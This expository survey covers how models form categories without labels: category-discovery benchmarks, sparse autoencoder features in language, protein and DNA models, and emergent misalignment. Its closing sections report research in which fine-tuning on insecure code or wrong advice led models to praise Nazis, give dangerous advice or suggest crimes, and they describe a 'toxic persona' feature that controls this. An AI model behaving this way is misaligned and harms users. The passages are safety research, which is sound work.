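Bian and colleagues estimate the number of categories without any labels from the target dataset. They use ImageNet classes for reference, and their score is based on both accuracy on the reference images and how close the group centres are to the class centres. After correcting for the reference classes, they obtained 197 for the 200 species in CUB and 38 for 37 breeds of cats and dogs, but 208 for the 257 categories in Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects. These results may make the method look better than it is, because Bian and colleagues call the number of reference classes the key factor in the estimate, and they used 150 for CUB and 20 for the pets, roughly in line with the true totals. Someone who didn't know roughly how many categories there were could have chosen a different number.

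### Coarse and fine groups

These estimates are wrong relative to the benchmark's labels, but a photograph does not determine how finely someone should classify it. Stanford Cars could have been labelled by manufacturer, model or exact variant. Vaze and colleagues therefore argue that the labels set the granularity, not the images. On this view, an estimate of the number of classes is an estimate of how finely someone would have divided the pool if they had followed the pattern of the existing labels.

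The same vectors can support groupings at more than one level of detail. Bian and colleagues plotted DINO's vectors for the 37 pet breeds in two dimensions, saw little more than a division between cats and dogs, and concluded that the network distinguishes only the coarse concepts. This contradicts their own table, in which plain k-means, set to find 37 groups in DINO's vectors, sorted the breeds with 73.0 percent accuracy. The breeds must already have formed fairly distinct groups within the two large clouds, though the plot did not show them. With two groups, k-means would probably have returned cats and dogs. The requested number of groups therefore determines the level of detail here, but it could not select among the taxonomies in Clevr-4 because each has ten classes.

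Clustering accuracy penalises a model for grouping data more finely than the labels do. Suppose the labels are species, each species has equal numbers of males and females, and the model puts each sex of each species in its own group. No group mixes two species, yet the score is 50 percent, because the scoring matches each species to only one of its two groups. A low score can therefore mean either that the groups mix categories or that they are too fine, and the only way to find out which is to inspect them.

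Subgroups inside a labelled class can matter a great deal in practice. In 2020, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this problem in medical imaging and called it *hidden stratification*. One of their examples was collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Many of the patients with this label had already received a chest drain. The single label concealed that a classifier recognised these treated cases much better than the untreated ones, which doctors most need to find.

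Later that year, Nimit Sohoni and colleagues proposed finding such subgroups by clustering. They trained a network on the coarse labels, clustered its vectors within each class, and retrained it to do well on the cluster where it performs worst. This can work because subgroups often stay separable in a network's vectors even though no label distinguishes them. It can fail because neural collapse can remove the differences within a class. The clusters may also reflect something other than the medically important division, such as the type of X-ray machine.

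The choice of labelled examples can also change how fine the grouping is. When Bian and colleagues trained their method with ImageNet as the reference, it reached 52.0 percent on CUB. With 492 classes from Open Images, it reached 33.3 percent, slightly below the 35.8 percent that k-means scored without training. They attribute the difference partly to the weaker hierarchy of classes in Open Images. On photographs of food, where the Open Images categories matched the target better, Open Images had a small advantage. But its pictures often show several things at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of granularity.

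### Whether the backbone has met the classes before

Pretraining data overlaps with the novel classes most clearly in ImageNet-100, a benchmark of 100 ImageNet classes, all of which were in DINO's pretraining data. With CLIP, the main concern is class names in the captions.

Yang and colleagues ran k-means on the vectors from both backbones, which gives a rough idea of what each had learned before any labels were used. The table shows percentage accuracy on all unlabelled images.

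| Dataset | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 72.7 | 62.7 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 77.1 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.0 | 46.0 |
| CUB birds | 34.3 | 46.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.8 | 42.5 |

DINO's leads on ImageNet-100 and pets fit the idea that prior exposure helps, since ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog. Exposure could also explain CLIP's large lead on cars, because people who post pictures of cars tend to mention which model they show. But the two backbones differ in training method as well as data, and DINO also leads on CIFAR-100, where Yang and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness to the low resolution of the images. Exposure also does not determine the final result, since CLIP overtook DINO on ImageNet-100 after training with SimGCD, with 88.6 percent against 83.0.

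Results on CUB suggest that remembered names cannot account for all of CPT's success. When CLIP was given the true names of all the species and chose the best match for each image, it classified 57.6 percent of the novel-species images correctly. CPT had no names for those species and reached 68.4 percent, although it was scored as a clustering method, which makes its task somewhat easier.

For a more direct control, Yang and colleagues looked for classes that the training captions had never named. CLIP's training captions are not public, so they used OpenCLIP, a version trained on the public collection LAION-400M. They searched all the captions in that collection for the names of 400 endangered species and found 180 species that no caption mentioned. These became the novel classes, and 180 of the other species became the known ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the methods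 they tested.

| Method | Known, DINO | Novel, DINO | Known, OpenCLIP | Novel, OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 baseline | 50.2 | 37.9 | 53.5 | 37.1 |
| PromptCAL | 54.2 | 44.6 | 57.1 | 47.4 |
| SimGCD | 59.5 | 37.9 | 61.0 | 40.8 |
| PIM | 52.2 | 41.3 | 58.0 | 36.4 |
| CPT | – | – | 65.0 | 48.8 |

With 360 classes, 48.8 percent is far above chance, so a model can form groups for species whose names were absent from its training text. CPT has a gap of 16 points between known and novel species. Most of this gap probably comes from the labels on the known species rather than from the missing names, because SimGCD has a gap of about 20 points with either backbone, and one of them, DINO, was trained without captions.

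For the four methods that ran on both backbones, switching from DINO to OpenCLIP raised average accuracy on known species by 3.4 points and left the average on novel species unchanged at 40.4 percent. We would expect this if captions helped only with the species they named. The evidence is weak, because the changes on novel species ranged from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 2.9, and the known species had labels as well as captions. A better test would compare species that appear in captions with species that do not, without labels for either group.

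The search also checked only for names. LAION-400M may well contain a photograph of an endangered frog captioned "frog on a leaf", in which case OpenCLIP would have learned from the frog's appearance without learning its species. Ruling this out would require searching the images, which is much harder than searching text because nobody has labelled the species in the 400 million pictures.

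## Categories that form when large models are trained without labels

OpenCLIP was not trained on the names of those endangered species, but it was trained on captions that people had written. A language model trains on plain text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the token that actually comes next serves as the correct answer. No label identifies the passage as part of a recipe or a complaint, yet models trained this way often come to represent such differences.

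### What a hidden distinction is worth

The loss is again the cross-entropy, here with base-2 logarithms, so it is 1 bit when the model gives the correct token a probability of one half and 2 bits when the probability is one quarter.

Suppose the training text contains two equally common kinds, such as recipes and news reports. After a certain phrase, a given word follows 90 percent of the time in recipes and 10 percent of the time in news reports. A model that ignores the kind of text sees the word half of the time, so its best guess is 50 percent, which costs 1 bit per prediction. A model that knows the kind can answer 90 or 10 percent, and its average cost is

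$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

The distinction is therefore worth 0.531 bits. In general, tracking a hidden distinction $C$ can lower the loss by the information that $C$ carries about the next token $Y$, beyond what the model already gets from the rest of the text it uses, $X$:

$$I(C; Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

$H$ is the average loss of the best possible predictor with the given information. The formula doesn't include labels for kinds of text, so training rewards any distinction that helps prediction, whether or not people have a word for it.

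The saving depends on how strong and how common the distinction is. If the word followed 55 percent of the time in recipes and 45 percent in news reports, knowing the kind of text would save only 0.007 bits. With the original percentages but recipes making up 1 percent of the text, the average saving would be 0.025 bits. If the distinction mattered for only one token in a thousand, these savings would be a thousand times smaller when averaged over all the text. The language of a passage affects nearly every word, so recognizing it saves a great deal, while recognizing a rare stylistic habit may save almost nothing.

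### What the argument leaves out

The calculation gives the gain available to a perfect predictor, but it does not guarantee that a real network will achieve it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) makes the link to hidden concepts formal by assuming that each next token $y$ depends on the earlier text $x$ only through hidden concepts $c$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

Its proof relates the network's vectors to $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of each concept given the text. The proof assumes enough training data, a sufficiently expressive network and training that finds a good solution. A network with limited capacity may leave out a useful distinction to represent more valuable ones, and training may miss a useful distinction even when the network has room for it.

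The information argument also doesn't determine how a network stores what it learns. A model with separate features for soup recipes and bread recipes could predict as well as one with a single feature for recipes. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that even an optimal predictor's internal vectors can vary in directions that the final layer ignores, so good predictions don't determine the form of the representation. The argument gives a reason to expect that a useful distinction can be recovered from the vectors, but experiments are needed to show whether it forms a single, identifiable category.

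### A unit for cat faces and a unit for sentiment

An early and famous experiment used pictures rather than text. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The network was trained to rebuild each picture from its own internal activity, while a penalty kept that activity sparse.

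The researchers then looked for single units that responded to particular things. They showed the network pictures of cat faces mixed with other pictures, tried 20 thresholds for each unit and kept the best one. The best unit separated cat faces from the rest with 74.8 percent accuracy. Answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8 percent, the share of pictures without cats. For human faces, the best unit reached 81.7 percent.

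The cat unit was thus a much weaker detector than its fame suggests. Le and colleagues also used labelled test pictures to choose the unit and its threshold, which favours a high score, but this probably explains little of the result, because the best unit in the same network before training reached only 66.0 percent. The face category evidently came from the faces in the training pictures. When the researchers removed the pictures in which a face detector found a face, the best unit's accuracy at detecting faces fell from 81.7 to 72.5 percent, below that of a simple filter.

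The best-known early case in text is the "sentiment neuron", which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a simple classifier on the units to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and found that it relied almost entirely on one unit. A single threshold on that unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30 percent accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.88 percent.

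The information argument may explain why this category formed. A reviewer who starts with a complaint will probably go on complaining, so the tone of the first sentence helps predict words in the rest of the review. The labels served only to locate the unit after training.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network wrote new reviews. A positive value produced praise and a negative value produced mostly complaints, though some of these contained a favourable sentence. The representation was less useful outside product reviews. On a large set of reviews of local businesses it scored 95.22 percent, slightly below a simple classifier that counted short phrases, and it did poorly at rating how similar two picture descriptions were in meaning.

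### Taking vectors apart with a sparse autoencoder

Most units are harder to interpret than the sentiment neuron because they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that involves many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, also trained without labels, that is designed to recover these directions.

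Researchers first run the original model on a large amount of text and collect its vectors at one layer. The autoencoder turns each vector $x$ into a longer list of activations $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

The function $\sigma$ removes negative values. Each $d_i$ is a direction in the original model's vector space, and the $m$ directions together form the dictionary. A common loss is

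$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes having many or large activations. A larger $\lambda$ makes the activations sparser but increases the error. The TopK variant has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each vector.

The designers choose the dictionary size $m$. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Each autoencoder had only about 35 to 44 features active at a time. The largest dictionary had less than half the squared error of the smallest.

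A dictionary can have a low error and still lose information that matters. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that squared error measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original, and doesn't directly measure whether someone could still predict a given property from it. Losing a distinction that shifts the vector only slightly could add little to the error.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

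To find out what a feature responds to, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common. To find out whether the model relies on the feature, they have to change it. One method subtracts the contributions of a chosen set $S$ of features from the model's vector $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

The model then continues its computation from $\tilde{h}$, and the researchers compare the output with the original. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models process stories, subtracts from the original vector in this way instead of replacing it with the autoencoder's copy, so the copy's errors cannot cause the change in output. A comparison with the same number of random features shows whether any disturbance of this kind would have had a similar effect.

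Researchers can also steer a model's output by raising a feature's activation, and have changed the behaviour of fine-tuned models this way. But steering a feature tests something different from removing it. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, a feature may predict sentiment, help to steer it, or contribute to the model's own decision about it, and each claim needs its own test. Radford and colleagues tested the first two. To test the third, researchers would have to disable the unit while the network reads ordinary reviews and check whether the network's predictions of later praise or complaint get worse.

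### Three kinds of gibberish

Some features in language models correspond to distinctions that few people would think to label. Base64 encodes any computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for base64 in a small language model. Leask and colleagues recount that a larger dictionary of features for that model had three for base64. One responded to letters in base64, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

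To most people, all of this looks like the same gibberish. A model that predicts the next character presumably benefits from separating the third group, because encoded text follows more regular patterns than an encoded image. The example fits the information argument well, since annotators would have been unlikely to provide this useful distinction.

It is hard to say whether an unfamiliar feature learned from text reflects something real, because text, unlike biology, rarely has an independent record to compare the feature with.

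### Protein features and missing annotations

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which a model can process like letters. ESM-2 is a protein model trained on these sequences alone. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains that training hides about 15 percent of the amino acids and the model predicts them from the rest. If a stretch of protein binds zinc, some amino acids become much more likely at certain positions, so a model that tracks zinc binding can make better predictions.

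Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2, expanding 320 units per layer into 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein annotations. For each pair of feature and concept, they computed

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

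Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that have the annotation. Recall is the share of annotated regions in which the feature is active at least once. One feature was active at just two positions in each of 45 regions of a certain enzyme type, and nowhere else. Its recall was 1 counted by region but only 0.011 counted by position, because the regions are hundreds of amino acids long. A feature can therefore score well even if it is finer than the annotation, whereas clustering accuracy would have penalised it.

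In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept with an $F_1$ above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins, compared with 46 of the original units. (A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives the number of features as 2,309.) Part of this difference arises because there were 32 times as many features as units; 25 percent of the features and 14 percent of the units matched a concept. The features also matched a wider range of concepts, up to 143 compared with 15 for the units.

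Simon and Zou repeated the analysis after shuffling ESM-2's weights, which destroyed what it had learned. No feature then matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds still each matched a single type of amino acid. An autoencoder can evidently find simple categories in the input even when the model has learned nothing, but the more complex categories depended on training.

Some of the apparent errors were gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature marked a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou found the motif recorded for the remaining protein in another database, InterPro. They used a second feature in the same way to find a missing annotation for a protein-cutting region.

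These cases are strong because evidence from outside the model confirmed them, but modest because biologists already knew both patterns and Swiss-Prot had only failed to record them for those proteins. Another feature suggested binding sites that no database listed for certain bacterial enzymes, and these still need laboratory tests. Existing databases leave plenty of room for such suggestions. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* mentions that a leading database of short protein motifs contained only about 350 as of 2025. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) treat features that help prediction but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

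Simon and Zou also tested whether ESM-2 uses some of its features. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features were active on glycines in this pattern. The researchers gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later, then raised the three features at the glycine only. The predicted probability of glycine rose at the hidden position too. Raising features that mark any glycine affected only the position where they were raised. The first three features therefore carried information about the repeating pattern, and this information affected the model's predictions. Simon and Zou chose this example because its outcome was easy to measure, so it may not be typical of more complex features.

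*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* also checks features against laboratory measurements of how well mutated proteins still work. Proteins lost more function when a mutation switched off a feature at more positions, although the autoencoder's training data included none of these measurements.

### Enzymes from a class the classifier has not seen

Newer protein models are much larger. ESMC-6B has six billion parameters and a published dictionary of 16,384 features, 64 of which are active at each amino acid. Biohub's *ESM Atlas* provides these features for about 6.8 billion proteins, including many that nobody has annotated.

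Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, tested whether the features help classify enzymes of an unfamiliar type. Biochemists divide enzymes into seven main classes by the reactions they speed up, and each class into subclasses. The researchers removed one subclass at a time from the labelled data, trained a classifier to predict the main class from the features, and tested it on the removed subclass, which was a novel class in the terms used for photographs.

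It chose the right main class for 47.7 percent of the proteins, averaged over 60 subclasses, while a classifier based on short runs of amino acids reached 26.6 percent. Hu and colleagues give chance as 14.3 percent, or one in seven, but the classes differ in size, and always guessing the largest would score about 23 percent on their full benchmark. The comparison with short runs is therefore more informative than the one with chance. The features contain some information about enzyme function that carries over to new subclasses.

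Hu and colleagues describe the method as needing no task-specific training, but that is true only of ESMC and its dictionary, since the classifier learned from labelled enzymes. For subclasses it had seen, the classifier was 78.9 percent accurate when it used only which features were active. This was no better than the 80.5 percent achieved by BLASTp, a standard tool that copies the annotation of the most similar known protein. Adding the strength of each feature raised the classifier's accuracy to 85.6 percent. Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 candidate enzymes among poorly characterised proteins, but they found these by matching keywords in existing records, so the list is not evidence about the features.

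### A feature for viral DNA

Evo 2 applies next-token prediction to DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports training on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. The developers used a sparse autoencoder to expand 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features. One feature was active mainly on prophages, stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. The developers found it by comparing activity inside and outside annotated prophages, so labels again served only to locate a feature the model had already learned.

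The feature also responded to the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections, and even to scrambled versions of them. This suggests that it does not simply reflect memorised viral sequences, and that "prophage" is only an approximate name, since the feature seems to partly track where viral DNA usually occurs.

Features found this way call for caution because, with 32,768 to choose from, some will match almost any annotation by luck. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), which uses the same dictionary, warns that features chosen and displayed on the same data are only candidate associations.

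Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, provided an outside test of the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it marked the prophages cleanly, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance:

| Method | Coefficient |
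|---|---|
| Prophage feature from the sparse autoencoder | 0.636 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's vectors with labels | 0.680 |
| Best conventional tool | about 0.79 |

The feature performs almost as well as the trained classifier, which is impressive for a category nobody specified, though a purpose-built tool outperforms both.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for prophages missing from the annotations. Their trained classifiers, built on several genome models, agreed on 305 unannotated regions. The researchers reviewed these by hand and judged 22 to be likely prophages and another 92 to be possible ones. Most of the remaining 191 showed only weak signs of viral origin or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. The annotations were incomplete, but the regions where the classifiers disagreed with them were far more often ambiguous than clear discoveries.

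### How the dictionary's size shapes the features

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the autoencoder as well as on the model it describes. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a larger autoencoder may instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

The reason is the sparsity penalty in the loss. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" each have length 1 and are at right angles. A dictionary with separate features rebuilds a blue square with two activations of 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" feature points along the sum of the two directions, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, so it needs only one activation of 1.41 and the penalty is $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries rebuild the vector perfectly, so the combined feature gives a lower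 loss whenever the dictionary has room for it. The nine combinations would then appear as categories even if the model itself handled colour and shape separately.

Small dictionaries have the opposite problem of missing information. Leask and colleagues compared the 768-feature dictionary for GPT-2 Small with one of 1,536 features and found that 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary usually reduced its error, so they contained information it lacked.

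Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions of another dictionary to see whether its features were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model that read descriptions of the parts picked the original feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The parts explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so the decomposition is incomplete, but the results count against the idea that a large enough dictionary would settle on one complete list of basic features.

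Choosing a dictionary's size resembles choosing $k$ in k-means, though the effects are less orderly. A broad feature can miss some of the cases it should cover. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short" because a separate feature already covers that word. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites average rates of up to about 0.35 for this *absorption*, which is more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Dictionaries that are too small tend to merge features that often occur together.

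The sparsity penalty can also determine whether a dictionary keeps a family or its members. *HiPACE* (2026) considers "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", and derives the penalty at which the cheaper solution changes:

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Here $k$ is the number of members active together, and $\alpha$ measures how far each differs from the shared direction. With three members and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. Keeping only "fruit" scores better above that threshold, while keeping the differences between the fruits scores better below it. The same model could thus seem to have one category or three, depending on a setting in the tool used to examine it.

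With synthetic data, the experimenter knows the true features and can check directly whether an autoencoder finds them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on such data. The autoencoders rebuilt the vectors almost perfectly, but none recovered all the true features. Failing to find a feature for kingfishers in a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model's vectors do not distinguish kingfishers, although finding one is some evidence that they do.

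### Descriptions are guesses

A feature has a number but no description, so someone has to decide what it represents. People cannot inspect every feature in dictionaries that typically contain 16,384 to 262,144 of them, as *DECODE* (2026) notes, so language models now write most of the descriptions. These can be wrong. A feature described as "anger" might respond to exclamation marks instead, and the passages that activate it most would fit either description. The critical survey treats a description as a hypothesis to test on new examples, including near misses that should not activate the feature. Calm sentences with exclamation marks would be a good test of the "anger" description.

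Simon and Zou had the language model Claude write descriptions of 1,200 protein features, then use them to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each feature. The median correlation between the predicted and true activations was 0.72, which means the descriptions were clearly informative, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about half of the variation. Features that reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder tend to get more accurate descriptions, according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026).

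A correct description can also make a feature sound more decisive than it is. In Hu and colleagues' study, GPT-5's description of the most informative feature for hydrolases, a main class of enzymes, matches the textbook chemistry of hydrolases. Yet by the study's measure, that feature supplies less than 5 percent of the information needed to tell whether an enzyme is a hydrolase.

Most protein features have no established meaning. *RumiFold* (2026), which trains a language model to fold proteins, compared features with more than 9,000 annotated concepts. In its final model, 13.7 percent of features received a label, as did 21.3 percent of those in the protein model that supplies its input and 1.1 percent of those in an untrained dictionary. The true shares may be higher, because the scoring counts a missing annotation against the feature. The unlabelled features could include undiscovered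 biology, known biology that the databases omit, and artefacts of the autoencoder, and the scores cannot be used to distinguish these.

### Features that can be read but are not used

Even an accurate description of a feature doesn't show whether the model uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this question for truth, a category that nobody marks in ordinary text. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to give false answers about whether each was true. They started with a probe, a simple classifier trained with labels to predict whether a statement is true from a weighted sum of the entries in the model's vectors, with weights $w$.

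They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and separately by how sensitive the model's own choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

The researchers then removed features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of general confusion.

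Some difference was to be expected, because the shared features had been selected partly for their influence on the answer. The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other. Removing the shared features then flipped 12.2 percent of answers, and removing the probe's own features flipped 8.5 percent. So the features a probe uses have some effect on the model's behaviour, but they are an unreliable guide to what drives it.

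The shared features also do not simply control whether the model answers honestly. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the answers did not become more accurate. The features seem to supply evidence for answering "True", and without it the model tends to answer "False".

Several studies try to measure the effects of features in general. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the model's weights to predict which words a feature responds to and which it makes more likely, then checks the predicted effects by intervention. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found that few features have the same effect wherever they are active. Even features for fixed information, such as facts, usually had effects that spread over several directions,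 though these effects were more regular than those of features involved in operations that depend on context. A feature with a clear meaning can therefore change the output in different ways in different passages.

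## What a small labelled set does to a pretrained model's own categories

Developers usually follow pretraining with fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on examples of how the model should respond. The two stages together resemble the experiments with photographs, with the pretraining text as the large unlabelled pool and the fine-tuning examples as the small labelled set. The examples set the model's answers for some cases, but its answers for others may depend on categories it formed during pretraining. If the model treats two cases as the same kind of thing, training on one should also change its behaviour on the other.

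This is only a hypothesis. If it is right, the category should exist before fine-tuning, and blocking it during fine-tuning should stop the new behaviour from spreading. Fine-tuning on examples that suggest a different category should make the behaviour spread to different cases.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to give archaic names when asked for a bird species. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), they reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then took on a broad 19th-century persona. A narrow rule about bird names would have fitted the examples just as well. The effect was much weaker in a model with public weights and not significant in the small model Qwen3-8B, so the examples alone do not determine how broadly a model generalises from them.

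*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Telling speakers apart helps a model predict the next words, so pretraining rewards it like any other useful distinction.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known result of this kind also comes from Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

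A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original rates as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6 percent figure is the fairer estimate because the original researchers chose the eight questions for their interesting answers.

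*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

One explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about who is answering. For examples $D$ made up of requests $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, Bayes' rule gives

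$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid D)}{P(\text{careful} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{careful})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{malicious})}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{careful})}$$

Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a careful author, and a malicious author is ten times as likely to supply flawed code without warning. Three examples make the two authors equally likely, and six make the odds 1,000 to 1 in favour of the malicious one. If a teacher has asked for flawed code, both authors are about equally likely to supply it, so the odds barely change. This calculation shows why the same code could have different effects depending on whether it was requested, although fine-tuning does not explicitly perform it.

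In later tests, the teaching control did not always prevent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the control's data and found almost no misalignment with the standard questions. When they added wording about preparing class materials, 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o reached only 0.3 percent in the same test. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that the teaching context did not protect Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers and the teaching version to 4.5 to 8.0 percent. This counts against the explanation, at least for that model.

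### A feature for toxic characters

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, examined GPT-4o's internals to find what had changed. They first reproduced the effect with insecure code, then extended it to wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Wrong advice led to more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtle errors led to slightly more than obvious ones.

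The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They gave the original and fine-tuned models 44 test questions and selected the 1,000 features whose average activity was most increased in the fine-tuned model. They raised each feature's activity in the original model and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

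The strongest feature responded, in ordinary text, mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Raising this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice, or to fiction.

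This suggests how training on wrong car advice could change a model's other behaviour. A model that has learned to imitate toxic or sarcastic characters can produce such advice by making one of those characters more active, which also brings out the character's other habits. Reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each of its own answers, also caused broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour was easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represented it.

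The category involves several features, though, not a single "evil" one. Raising the toxic feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, while raising a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. Obviously wrong training answers activated sarcasm features, while subtly wrong ones activated a feature for understatement. None of the fine-tuned models behaved exactly like the original model with one feature raised.

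The interventions also don't show how much the fine-tuned models rely on these features. The researchers chose the features partly for their effect on misalignment, and raising a feature's activity can have effects that its ordinary activity does not. Lowering the toxic feature's activity in misaligned models gives better evidence, but it doesn't test whether blocking the feature during fine-tuning would have stopped the behaviour from spreading.

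### Finding the category before fine-tuning

Nadaf carried out that test, using an unmodified copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to find the relevant directions. The model read each response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical both times, the difference between the model's internal vectors reflected how the speaker was described. Nadaf extracted four main directions from these differences in each of four subject areas. The directions for different areas overlapped far more than random ones would.

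Nadaf fixed the directions before training any misaligned model, then removed them from the model's vectors throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. In a second test, Nadaf added them to the original model without fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

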